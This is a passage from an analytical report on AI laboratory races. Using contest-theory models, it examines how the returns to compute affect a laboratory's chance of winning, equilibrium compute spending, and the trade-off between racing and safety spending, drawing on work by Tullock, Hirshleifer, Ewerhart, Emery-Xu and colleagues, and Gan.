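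Suppose luck enters through research, so that a laboratory that finds a better algorithm multiplies its effective compute by a random factor θ. Its capability is then q(x·θ). If q is increasing, the laboratory with the larger x·θ wins, even if the measured curve saturates or follows a power law. As with shocks that multiply output, the odds of winning therefore depend only on the ratio of the laboratories' compute, and the contest is exactly Tullock's if ln θ has a Gumbel distribution.

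How decisive a compute lead would be depends on how much laboratories differ in efficiency. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and achieved similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. If a fivefold difference were one standard deviation, r would be about 1.1 and a laboratory with twice its rival's compute would win 69 percent of the time. One pair of models is not enough to estimate the typical difference.

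The shape of q matters again when luck comes later, for example from a failed deployment or customers who prefer the weaker product. It also matters if the value of a new algorithm depends on a laboratory's compute.

### Compute and calendar time

Ho and colleagues found that since 2023 the best models have gained about 0.55 index units a year. Training compute grew exponentially over the same period, so the index rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Logarithmic returns would produce this trend, but other returns curves could have produced it too, because algorithms were also improving.

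At the average slope of 0.168, compute growth of 4.1-fold a year adds 0.24 units a year. Algorithms must supply the other 0.31 units, which agrees with Ho and colleagues' direct estimate of about 0.3. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a substantial bend in the returns to compute could go undetected.

Suppose, for instance, that the true λ is −0.1. Over three years, compute grows 69-fold and its contribution falls from 0.24 to about 0.16 units a year. If the contribution of algorithms rises from 0.31 to 0.39 over the same period, the index still grows by a steady 0.55 units a year. If λ is +0.1 instead, the contribution of compute rises to 0.36, and the index grows at the same steady rate if the contribution of algorithms falls to 0.19.

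Pooling models from different years can also inflate the slope, for the same reason as in the historical chess and Go data. When Ho and colleagues included the release date in their regression, the implied slope fell from 0.22 to about 0.12. The lower figure isn't reliable either, because compute grew and algorithms improved too closely together for a regression to separate their effects well.

An automatic search for a change in the trend's pace found one in April 2024, when growth went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A change of method explains this at least as well as increasing returns to log compute, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The search is also prone to false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average.

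Epoch AI updates the index on a different scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's score thus rose two points between the two editions, which equals Astra's lead over it in the first.

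Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) describes a new version that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Small gaps therefore need caution, as do trends that combine values from different versions.

These values add no points to the returns curve because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the training compute of their closed 2026 models. Ho and colleagues could compare models only up to budgets of around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the evidence from language models effectively stops in 2025.

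A single index also hides differences between fields that could decide a race. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, so Astra would not be the leader if the prize depended on software. Returns to compute might also differ between the two fields, in which case each would have its own exponent.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

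Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by x^γ, so that its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. If every laboratory adopts it, logarithmic returns become

q(x) = a(1 + γ) ln x

This is still a logarithm, with a higher exponent. The contest keeps the same form, although the capability of the best models would grow faster over time as methods with larger γ arrived.

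If only one laboratory has the method, the ratio form no longer holds. When both laboratories use the same compute x, the odds for the one with the method are x^(γa/s), which depend on scale. With a/s = 1 and γ = 0.1, for example, its odds rise by 26 percent with each tenfold increase in both laboratories' compute. In this way, secrecy could make a race more decisive as it grows, even though each method's returns curve is logarithmic.

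Ho and colleagues considered whether progress makes the scaling curve steeper instead of shifting it upward, but had too little data to test this. Their rough estimates of how much capability improved at a fixed compute budget range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with no clear trend across budgets.

### Compute used while a model runs

Models use compute during training and also at inference, when they can reason for longer about a task or make several attempts at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's main paper on the task horizon, lists inference compute among the factors that could change the trend. The slopes Ho and colleagues found relate only to training compute, so some of what they count as algorithmic progress may be a return to inference compute.

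Fogelson and colleagues report that, for repeated attempts with a way to check the answers, the logarithm of the success rate is −ak^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are positive constants. Their curve for accuracy against training compute has the same shape, so the success rate levels off near 100% while the number of nines in it keeps rising. For the task horizon, they cite an analysis in which Toby Ord found sharply diminishing returns to inference compute.

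The two kinds of compute might simply add up, as they roughly do in Hex. If a laboratory always splits its compute between training and inference in the same proportions, and each has logarithmic returns, then

q(x) = (a₁ + a₂) ln x

apart from a constant, where a₁ measures returns to training and a₂ returns to inference. If inference stops helping, the exponent falls from (a₁ + a₂)/s to a₁/s. The contest becomes less decisive but doesn't drift towards a coin toss, as it would with saturating returns to everything. No established formula combines the two for language models, and Fogelson and colleagues leave that for later work.

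### AI that speeds up AI research

A laboratory with more compute may get better algorithms as well as larger models, because it can run more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in their main model by making experimental compute the only input to algorithmic research, which rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input and cite estimates for OpenAI in which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises with research input to the power 0.95. Research input combines compute (weight 0.33) and labour (weight 0.67).

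These figures give a rough idea of how automated research would change the contest. The table shows the exponent of the task horizon with respect to a laboratory's total compute, and the chance of winning with a two-to-one lead when the score is the log horizon and s = 1.

| Algorithms and research labour | Horizon exponent | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory has the same algorithms | 0.45 | 58% |
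| Private algorithms, fixed number of human researchers | 0.60 | 60% |
| Private algorithms, labour in proportion to compute | 0.89 | 65% |
| Private algorithms, labour in proportion to effective compute | 1.64 | 76% |

The third row might describe a laboratory that runs AI researchers on a fixed share of its chips. In the last row, better algorithms also let the laboratory run more of these researchers on the same chips, which speeds up the search for still better algorithms. The exponent almost doubles, but the horizon is still a power of compute, so the contest success function keeps its ratio form.

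A value of λ can describe the race only because the feedback is weak enough. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.64 percent (0.95 × 0.67), and the successive gains add up to a finite total. If the product were above 1, efficiency would accelerate even with constant compute, and a small early lead could grow without limit, which no value of λ would describe. The 0.64 figure is a rough estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use only for a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

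In its paper, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once the task horizon reached tens of hours. There is now some evidence that AI systems have become useful for this research. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that does, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. OpenAI was judging its own product, and a threshold for what a model can do doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

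Tests on ordinary work provide evidence against this. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet automate them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the capability index. A model that falls short of that standard can still save researchers a lot of time, and it may be better at running experiments on AI systems than at graphic design.

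Setting aside false alarms, simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest that the index would reveal a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But without published compute figures, outsiders couldn't tell whether automated research or larger training runs had caused the speedup.

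## How the form changes equilibrium spending

The returns curve sets how much another unit of compute adds to a laboratory's chance of winning, and therefore how much compute the laboratory wants to buy. Suppose two laboratories choose their compute at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, and each maximises its expected profit:

πᵢ = V·pᵢ − c·xᵢ

The loser gets no refund. The prize V is fixed, so the model leaves out any shared risk of catastrophe. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither laboratory could raise its profit by changing only its own choice. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

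### The first-order condition

Differentiating the logistic formula for p₁ gives

∂p₁/∂x₁ = p₁·p₂·q′(x₁)/s

Laboratory 1 stops buying when one more unit of compute raises its expected winnings by exactly c. If both laboratories have the same compute x, each wins half the time, p₁·p₂ is 1/4, and the condition is V·q′(x)/(4s) = c. In terms of the local exponent r(x) = x·q′(x)/s, this becomes

V·r(x)/(4x) = c

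Rearranging gives c·x = V·r(x)/4. Each laboratory spends a quarter of the prize times the local exponent, so together they spend a share r(x)/2 of the prize, which economists call rent dissipation. With r = 1, they spend half of the prize. If the exponents from board games carried over to a race, the share would be 28 percent at the Connect Four value of 0.55 and 63 percent at the Hex value of 1.25.

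For the λ family, r(x) is (a/s)·x^λ, and solving for x gives

x* = (V·a/(4·c·s))^(1/(1 − λ))

for any λ below 1.

The shape of the noise has little effect on this result because it affects spending by evenly matched laboratories only through the probability that their luck is almost exactly balanced. If returns are logarithmic and the noise is scaled so that a two-to-one lead wins two times in three, each side spends 25.0 percent of the prize under logistic noise, 24.8 percent under normal noise and 26.5 percent under Cauchy noise.

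### Larger prizes and cheaper compute

The exponent 1/(1 − λ) is the percentage by which compute rises when the prize grows by 1 percent. Spending is proportional to the prize under logarithmic returns. It rises more than proportionally if λ is between 0 and 1, and less than proportionally if λ is negative. The table gives each laboratory's compute when a/s and c are both 1.

| Returns curve | V = 3 | V = 4 | V = 6 | V = 10 |
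|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating (λ = −0.15) | 0.78 | 1 | 1.42 | 2.22 |
| Logarithmic (λ = 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 0.56 | 1 | 2.25 | No pure equilibrium |
| Linear (λ = 1) | 0 | 0 | No pure equilibrium | No pure equilibrium |

Doubling the prize from 3 to 6 doubles equilibrium spending under the logarithm, quadruples it under the square root and multiplies it by 1.8 under the saturating curve. For λ between −0.1 and 0.05, the range that seemed compatible with the game results, a tenfold increase in the prize would multiply compute by 8 to 11. If luck acted directly on the length of task a model can complete, λ would be near 0.45 and the same increase would multiply compute by about 66, provided a pure equilibrium still existed.

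Cheaper compute raises x* in the same way as a larger prize, since x* depends only on V/c. Under the ratio form, halving the unit cost doubles the compute each laboratory buys and leaves its outlay at rV/4. Under the square-root form, the same cut quadruples compute and doubles the outlay. Under the saturating curve, it lowers the outlay by about 9 percent. Laboratories that spend more as chips get cheaper may therefore face increasing returns to log compute, although a growing prize would produce the same pattern.

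### The ratio form up to r = 2

The first-order condition finds a point where small changes in spending don't pay, but a large change might. In the ratio form, each side's profit at x* is

V/2 − rV/4 = (V/2)·(1 − r/2)

This is negative when r is above 2, so a laboratory would do better to buy nothing. But both buying nothing can't be an equilibrium, because then the smallest purchase would win the prize for certain.

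When r is 2 or less, x* is an equilibrium whatever the size of the prize. In the limiting case r = 2, a laboratory that buys z times as much compute as a rival at x* wins with probability z²/(1 + z²) and spends z/2 times the value of the prize. Since 2z ≤ 1 + z² for every z, the probability never exceeds z/2, so the laboratory can do no better than break even, which it does at z = 1.

Tullock applied the first-order solution above r = 2 as well, and concluded that competitors might spend more than the prize is worth. With r = 3, the formula gives total spending of 150 percent of the prize. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that this isn't an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both sides randomise, and their total spending averages no more than the prize, because either side can avoid a loss by staying out.

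In one example from Baye and colleagues, two players with r = 3 compete for a prize of 3 and can spend only whole units. In equilibrium, each spends nothing with probability 1/7, one unit with probability 3/7 and two units with probability 3/7. All three choices have the same expected profit, 3/14, so neither player has a reason to change the mix. Together they spend 86 percent of the prize on average. Baye and colleagues found that this average rises to the whole prize as the units become very small relative to the prize.

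They also used the theory to explain an experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of people competed for eight dollars. With r = 1, the theory predicts that each person spends two dollars, and the subjects spent 2.24. With r = 3, the first-order formula predicts six dollars each, a total of 150 percent of the prize, but the subjects spent 3.34 each, a total of 84 percent. This is much closer to what the randomised equilibrium predicts.

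Ewerhart's *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (2014) proved that when players can spend any amount, the randomised equilibrium has them choose from infinitely many separate spending levels, which get closer together near zero. In his numerical solution for r = 3, each side spends 60 percent of the prize with probability 0.79, 14 percent with probability 0.14, and smaller amounts the rest of the time. Ewerhart calls amounts between the two highest levels "halfhearted" because they are too small to compete with a decisive effort and needlessly large against a rival that spends little. His *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) shows that the two-player game has only one equilibrium in randomised strategies.

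Total spending can exceed the prize even when it equals the prize on average. With r = 3, both sides choose the highest level 63 percent of the time (0.79 squared), and together they then spend 120 percent of the prize. In the all-pay auction, total spending exceeds the prize half the time with two players, and the share approaches 44 percent as the number of players grows without limit, according to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*. So total spending can be more likely to exceed the prize in a fairly decisive Tullock contest than in an all-pay auction, where the larger spender always wins.

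### The difference form below and above 4c/k

With linear returns, q′(x) is constant, so x drops out of the first-order condition. When two laboratories have equal compute, an extra unit raises the buyer's chance of winning by k/4, however much they both have. The logistic curve is steepest at this point, so if kV/4 is less than c, no purchase pays for itself. Each laboratory then does best to buy nothing, whatever its rival does, and each has an even chance of winning the prize.

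Hirshleifer illustrated this with k = 0.04, c = 1 and a prize of 100, which is the largest prize for which both sides spend nothing. Each side then has an expected profit of 50. With the value of k used in the first table of this report, where a lead of 100 units gives odds of 2 to 1, neither side would spend anything on a prize worth less than about 577 units of compute. Under the ratio form with r = 1, each side would spend about 144 units on a prize worth 577.

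Hirshleifer called the zero-spending outcome peace. He considered the ratio form's failure ever to predict peace a crucial flaw, since two-sided peace does occur. The square-root curve doesn't allow peace either, because its slope at zero is infinite, so the first purchase is always worth making. Peace therefore requires a finite slope at zero, which linear returns provide, as do some other curves.

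Chips that a laboratory already owns also affect its spending. If returns are logarithmic in total compute and both laboratories start with a stock h, each buys enough to raise its stock to rV/(4c), or nothing if it already has more. Two laboratories with large stocks could therefore stop buying even though the ratio form holds exactly in total compute. A fall in chip prices or a larger prize would make them start buying again.

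When kV is greater than 4c, the difference form has no pure equilibrium between equal laboratories. With k = c = 1 and V = 6, a laboratory's best reply is to outspend its rival by 1.32 units, as long as the rival spends less than about 3.17. Above that level, keeping up costs too much, and the best reply is to spend nothing. Both laboratories cannot be ahead at once, so they cannot both be spending their best reply. If one spends nothing, the other cuts its spending to 1.32, and the first then does better by outspending it again.

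Ewerhart and Sun (2018), in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest*, proved that the game has a single equilibrium, in which each side randomises over a finite number of spending levels that always include zero. For V = 6 there are two levels. Suppose a laboratory buys nothing with probability w and y units otherwise. For its rival to be indifferent between the two levels, whatever w is, y must satisfy

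V·(1/(1 + exp(−y)) − 1/2) = y

which gives y = 2.58. The probability w must then make y the rival's best positive amount, which gives w = 0.45. On average each laboratory buys 1.41 units, and the two together spend 47 percent of the prize. By V = 7, two levels are no longer enough, because a laboratory could gain by buying a small amount instead of nothing.

It is more natural to read the probabilities in the randomised equilibrium as each laboratory's uncertainty about what its rival will do, since few people would expect a laboratory to choose its spending at random. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that players can also reach this equilibrium by trial and error. If each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the other's past behaviour, the frequencies of their choices converge to the equilibrium probabilities. This result is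 useful for a contest that the same players repeat many times, but not very useful for a race that takes place once.

The assumption that both sides choose at the same time matters more in the difference form than in the ratio form. In the example with V = 6, if one laboratory could visibly commit to slightly more than 3.17 units before its rival decided, the rival would buy nothing. The first laboratory would then win 96 percent of the time, and its expected profit would be 2.58 instead of 1.59. In the ratio form with r = 1 and equal prizes, both laboratories buy V/(4c) whether they choose in turn or at the same time.

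### When intermediate curves lose their pure equilibrium

For curves between the logarithm and the straight line, if a laboratory uses z times x* in compute while its rival stays at x*, the laboratory's log-odds of winning are (r*/λ)·(z^λ − 1), where r* is the local exponent at x*. The laboratory spends r*·z/4 times the value of the prize. Whether x* is an equilibrium therefore depends only on λ and r*.

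If λ is zero or negative, x* is an equilibrium whenever r* is at most 2, as in the ratio form. A negative λ makes deviations less attractive, because the saturating curve lies below the logarithm that touches it at x*. If λ is positive, the limit on r* is lower, because a laboratory that buys almost nothing keeps some chance of winning. The limit is about 1.89 for λ = 0.5 and about 1.0 for λ = 0.9, and it reaches zero at λ = 1.

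With positive λ, r* also grows with the prize. For the square-root curve with a/s = c = 1, it equals V/4, so the pure equilibrium should fail when V is about 7.55. A direct comparison of profits confirms this:

| Prize | Compute x* | Profit at x* | Best small purchase | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 3.52 | 0.234 | 0.08 | 0.218 |
| 7.6 | 3.61 | 0.190 | 0.07 | 0.208 |

At V = 7.6, a laboratory does better to buy 0.07 units, although it then wins less than 4 percent of the time. No unequal pair of purchases is an equilibrium either, because with equal prizes the two first-order conditions require the returns curve to have the same slope at both purchases, and its slope is different at every point. The laboratories therefore have to randomise above V = 7.55, as they do in Hirshleifer's contest above V = 4c/k.

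Under the saturating curve, r* falls as the prize grows, so a larger prize makes the pure equilibrium more secure. With λ = −0.15 and the same parameters, that equilibrium fails only for prizes below about 0.02.

### Prizes of 400 and 100

Laboratories may value victory differently, for example because one has other businesses that would benefit from the best AI system. Hirshleifer gave one side a prize of 400 and the other a prize of 100, with k = 0.04 and c = 1. The smaller prize is exactly at the limit of 4c/k, so the side competing for it buys nothing. The other side buys until 400·k·p₁·p₂ = 1, where p₁·p₂ is 1/16 and p₁ is 0.933. This requires a lead of ln(p₁/p₂)/k, or 65.8 units.

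For the ratio form, Goel and Goyal (2023), in *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, give an equilibrium formula that, without ties, reduces to

xᵢ = Vᵢ·r·p₁·p₂/c, with p₁/p₂ = (V₁/V₂)^r

With r = 1, the stronger side wins four times in five, and the two sides buy 64 and 16 units.

| | Ratio form, r = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's compute | 64 | 65.8 |
| Weaker side's compute | 16 | 0 |
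| Stronger side wins | 80% | 93.3% |
| Stronger side's profit | 256 | 307.4 |
| Weaker side's profit | 4 | 6.7 |

The stronger side spends almost the same amount in both columns, but the weaker side spends nothing in the difference form. The weaker side also does better there, even though its chance of winning is lower, at 6.7 percent, because it saves all the money it would have spent. Hirshleifer called this outcome one-sided submission. It can't happen in the ratio form, because a side that faced no opposition would cut its own spending almost to zero, and the other side would then start spending again.

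The comparison depends on the chosen value of k. If k were 0.01, neither side would buy anything, and the side with the smaller prize would win half the time.

The λ family connects the two columns. When both sides buy something in a pure equilibrium, dividing one first-order condition by the other gives

x₁/x₂ = (V₁/V₂)^(1/(1 − λ))

A fourfold difference in prizes leads to a fourfold difference in compute if λ = 0, a 16-fold difference if λ = 0.5, and a 3.3-fold difference if λ = −0.15. As λ approaches 1, the compute ratio grows without limit, and the share of compute held by the side with the smaller prize approaches zero.

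A difference in costs has the same effect, because V and c matter only through V/c. Suppose both laboratories value victory at 400, but one pays 1 per unit of compute and the other pays 4. Under the ratio form with r = 1, they again buy 64 and 16 units. Each spends 64, so outsiders who saw only their budgets would conclude that they were evenly matched.

In Hirshleifer's example, the weaker side keeps spending nothing until its prize reaches about 137. Once the prize rises above 100, the last unit of a moderate purchase would raise the side's chances by enough to cover that unit's cost, but the first units, bought while it is far behind, would still lose money.

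Above that point, the equilibrium is what Ewerhart calls insurgency. The stronger side buys a fixed amount, and the weaker side usually buys nothing but occasionally tries to overtake the stronger side. Under his formulas, with prizes of 400 and 150, the stronger side buys 79 units and wins 82 percent of the time. The weaker side buys nothing 81 percent of the time and 112 units otherwise. If the prizes are closer together and both are large enough, both sides randomise, which Ewerhart calls war. He proves that each combination of prizes has exactly one equilibrium, for both logistic and normal noise.

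Unequal prizes also narrow the range in which the ratio form has a pure equilibrium. The weaker side makes a profit only if r·p₁ is at most 1, which is the same as

r ≤ 1 + (V₂/V₁)^r

With equal prizes, this gives the usual limit of 2 for the exponent. With prizes of 400 and 100, the limit is about 1.19, slightly below the exponent measured in Hex. Above this limit, the weaker side would lose money if it always competed, so at least one side has to randomise. Ewerhart notes that his insurgency equilibrium has a counterpart in Tullock contests.

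### Rising marginal cost

Hirshleifer's contest has no equilibrium in which both sides choose a definite positive amount, partly because the marginal cost of compute is constant. At any pair of budgets, an extra unit raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, so if unit costs are equal and prizes are unequal, at least one side would gain by changing its spending. Hirshleifer pointed out that rising marginal cost can remove this obstacle, because the larger spender then pays more for its last unit, which can offset its larger prize. An AI laboratory might face rising costs if it has to outbid other buyers for scarce chips or build data centres where electricity is expensive.

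Let x units cost γx²/2, so that the last unit costs γx. With equal prizes, the first-order condition for the difference form becomes kV/4 = γx, and each laboratory buys

x* = kV/(4γ)

However small the prize, both sides buy something, because the first unit costs almost nothing.

Goel and Goyal prove that the equilibrium is unique and each side buys compute in proportion to its prize, as long as the curve for the chance of winning doesn't bend too sharply relative to the cost curve. For logistic noise, the result holds if the larger prize is below about 10.4·γ/k². With prizes of 400 and 100, k = 0.04 and γ = 1/16, the two sides buy 43.2 and 10.8 units. The stronger side then wins 78.5 percent of the time, close to the 80 percent that the ratio form gives, although the contest success function is still Hirshleifer's.

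Rising marginal costs of compute create diminishing returns to money. If x units of compute cost γx²/2, a budget of m dollars buys √(2m/γ) units. Capability is linear in compute, so it grows with the square root of money. Money has a constant unit cost of 1, so the contest is equivalent to the λ = 0.5 case with money in place of compute. In the example, the stronger side buys four times as much compute but spends 16 times as much money, which matches the formula for λ = 0.5.

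Marginal cost that rises in proportion to compute restores definite spending levels for moderate prizes but not for very large ones. With equal prizes, the equivalence implies that the pure equilibrium fails when V exceeds about 15.1·γ/k², which corresponds to the limit of 7.55 found above.

### More than two laboratories

With n equal laboratories, each wins with probability 1/n, and the first-order condition becomes

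c·x = V·r(x)·(n − 1)/n²

Under the ratio form, n laboratories together spend a share r·(n − 1)/n of the prize. Each additional laboratory lowers what the others spend but raises the total. With r = 1, two laboratories spend 25 percent of the prize each (50 percent in total), three spend 22 percent each (67 percent in total) and five spend 16 percent each (80 percent in total).

Total spending can't exceed the prize in a pure equilibrium, so r can be at most n/(n − 1). *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* gives the same condition. Above this limit, the first-order solution gives every player a loss. Ewerhart adds that symmetric equilibria in which players randomise exist only above the limit. The limit is 2 for two laboratories, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. An exponent of 1.25 is therefore well below the limit for two laboratories, but would leave five with no profit.

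In the difference form, extra competitors tend to drop out instead of spending a little less. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) shows that when noise is high or moderate, the equilibrium is pure and at most one player spends anything. This can happen even if the players are identical. For example, if three laboratories with k = c = 1 compete for a prize of 4.4 and all buy nothing, each wins a third of the time and expects a profit of 1.47. If one buys 1.32 units, its chance of winning rises to 65 percent and its expected profit to 1.55. The other two then do best to stay at zero and expect 0.77 each.

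The laboratory that moves into the lead gains only 0.08, while the other two lose 0.70 each. The model does not determine which of the three is the active one.

When noise is low, some players randomise their spending. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* shows that, with c = 1, the most an active player might then spend is close to the second-largest prize, and all other players are certain to spend nothing. These include everyone whose prize is smaller than the second-largest.

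## What changes for safety and compute restrictions

In the spending model, laboratories used all their compute to try to win. A laboratory that uses part of its compute for safety has less left for the race, and the returns curve determines how much this lowers its chance of winning. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

### The cost of caution

Suppose two laboratories have equal compute and one moves 20 percent of its compute to safety work that does not improve capability. Under the ratio form, its odds of winning become 0.8^r. With r = 0.55, the exponent from Connect Four, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 46.9 percent. With r = 1.25, the exponent from Hex, it falls to 43.1 percent. These figures are the same however much compute the two laboratories start with.

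For the other curves in the λ family, the log-odds are

ln(p₁/p₂) = −r(x)·(1 − 0.8^λ)/λ

The factor multiplying the local exponent r(x) lies between 0.20 and 0.23 for every λ from −0.15 to 1, so how much caution lowers a laboratory's odds of winning depends almost entirely on r(x). The table gives the cautious laboratory's chance of winning when r(x) is 1 at 100 units of compute.

| Returns curve | 100 units each | 1,000 units each | 10,000 units each |
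|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (λ = 1) | 45.0% | 11.9% | Under 0.001% |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 44.7% | 33.9% | 10.8% |
| Logarithmic (λ = 0) | 44.4% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Saturating (λ = −0.15) | 44.4% | 46.0% | 47.2% |

Under linear returns, a safety budget that costs a small laboratory five percentage points would cost a very large one the race.

Both laboratories might take this into account when they decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose each has x units and gives z of them to safety, and a 1 percent increase in z raises the probability that its system is safe by θ percent. Assume also that losing is worth nothing, and neither is winning with an unsafe system. One more unit of safety compute then raises the probability of a safe system by a proportion θ/z and lowers the chance of winning by a proportion q′(x − z)/(2s). Setting the two equal gives

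z/(x − z) = 2θ/r(x − z)

where r(x − z) is the local exponent at the compute left for the race.

With logarithmic returns, each laboratory devotes a fixed share of its compute to safety. If θ is 0.1, so that doubling safety compute raises the probability of a safe system by about 7 percent, the share is 27 percent at r = 0.55 and 14 percent at r = 1.25. With linear returns, each laboratory devotes a fixed amount to safety, 2θ/k. At the value of k used earlier, where a lead of 100 units gives odds of 2 to 1, that amount is 29 units, which is 29 percent of a budget of 100 but 0.3 percent of a budget of 10,000. With saturating returns, the safety share rises as the laboratories grow.

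The value of θ here is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. Some safety work also makes a system more useful to customers, and in those cases caution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage than these figures suggest.

### Decisiveness and information about rivals

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the same trade-off for two states building a dangerous military technology. Each state has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is capability minus safety, and a performance lead of d gives it odds of winning of exp(m·d), so m measures decisiveness. The winner deploys the technology, which causes a disaster with probability one minus the winner's safety level. Both states get 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures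 enmity.

Their main result is that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The reason is easiest to see when the two states are equally capable and know it. The first-order condition then gives a safety level of

2/(m·η)

or 1 if this is larger than 1. With η = 0.9, both states choose full safety as long as m is below about 2.2. At m = 4 the probability of disaster is 44 percent, and at m = 10 it is 78 percent. A small cut in safety buys a larger improvement in the odds when m is high, and since both states make the same cut, neither gains from it.

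Knowing each other's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the one behind has little chance even if it skips precautions, but those that discover they are level may abandon most of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Publishing both sides' capabilities is therefore safer than letting each side know only its own, except at high m.

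In simulations from a preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), public information was the more dangerous case only when m was above about 6. The simulations let capability vary between 0 and 1.44 and set enmity at 0.9. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that public information could be the most dangerous case, but it assumed that the state with the higher performance always wins, which corresponds to an infinite m. In the draft, the safest case is the one in which states don't even know their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

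The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because losers tend to be weaker states that take fewer precautions, and partly because each state can rely on the other's efforts.

At m = 6, a state with full safety has odds of about 1 to 400 against an equally capable rival with none. If performance is proportional to the logarithm of compute, the model is a Tullock contest in compute with exponent r, and full safety has the same effect on the odds as dividing compute by e^(m/r). At the Hex exponent of 1.25, m = 6 would mean that full safety reduces the odds as much as giving up 99.2 percent of compute. If full safety instead used half of a laboratory's compute, m would be only 0.87, and equally matched rivals would choose full safety. The threshold of 6 applies to one spread of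 capabilities, so it is at best a rough guide. Still, it suggests that publishing capabilities would usually help if exponents in a race are no higher than those in games.

Emery and colleagues chose the exponential form for other reasons. Their averages over possible rivals don't converge with the ratio form, and they accept Hirshleifer's view that the ratio form suits only conflicts under ideal conditions. They expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from scaling up known algorithms, and less decisive if researchers still have to find the right ones. This expectation concerns the noise scale s and is compatible with any returns curve.

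### Gan's race in months

In Gan's model, three laboratories compete through a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. The odds depend on arrival dates, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075. Faster research is more dangerous because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. Each laboratory keeps all the benefit of a head start but takes only a third of the extra danger into account.

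The first four columns of the table are Gan's results. The last column, the local exponent with respect to compute, is this report's calculation.

| Case | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, κ = 0.075 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.42 |
| Racing, κ halved | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% | 0.27 |
| Racing, κ doubled | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 0.74 |
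| No reward for speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 0 |

If a common rule set the research share to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, the share would fall to 0.06 percent. The takeoff period would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent. If only one laboratory adopted that share, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57 percent. The restrained laboratory's chance of winning would fall from one third to about 1 percent (this report's calculation).

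Requiring more safety work has a smaller effect than limiting research. Gan finds that when every laboratory must put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, the laboratories raise their research share to 75 percent, the most the rule allows, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. He concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

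To find the exponent for compute, treat −κT(x) as q(x)/s, where T(x) is the arrival date of a laboratory with research share x. In Gan's model, one more unit of research share brings arrival forward by

(1 − e^(−γT))/(g·x)

months. Here g = 0.116 is the monthly growth rate of compute, which doubles every six months, and γ is half of g. Multiplying by κ·x gives the local exponent:

r(x) = (κ/g)·(1 − e^(−γT))

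At the racing share of 50 percent, T is 18 months and the exponent r is 0.42. At very small shares, T is long, the last factor approaches 1, and r approaches κ/g, or 0.65. An 800-fold change in the research share therefore changes r by only about half, whereas under linear returns it would change r 800-fold. Near the racing share, the curve saturates mildly, with a local λ of about −0.18.

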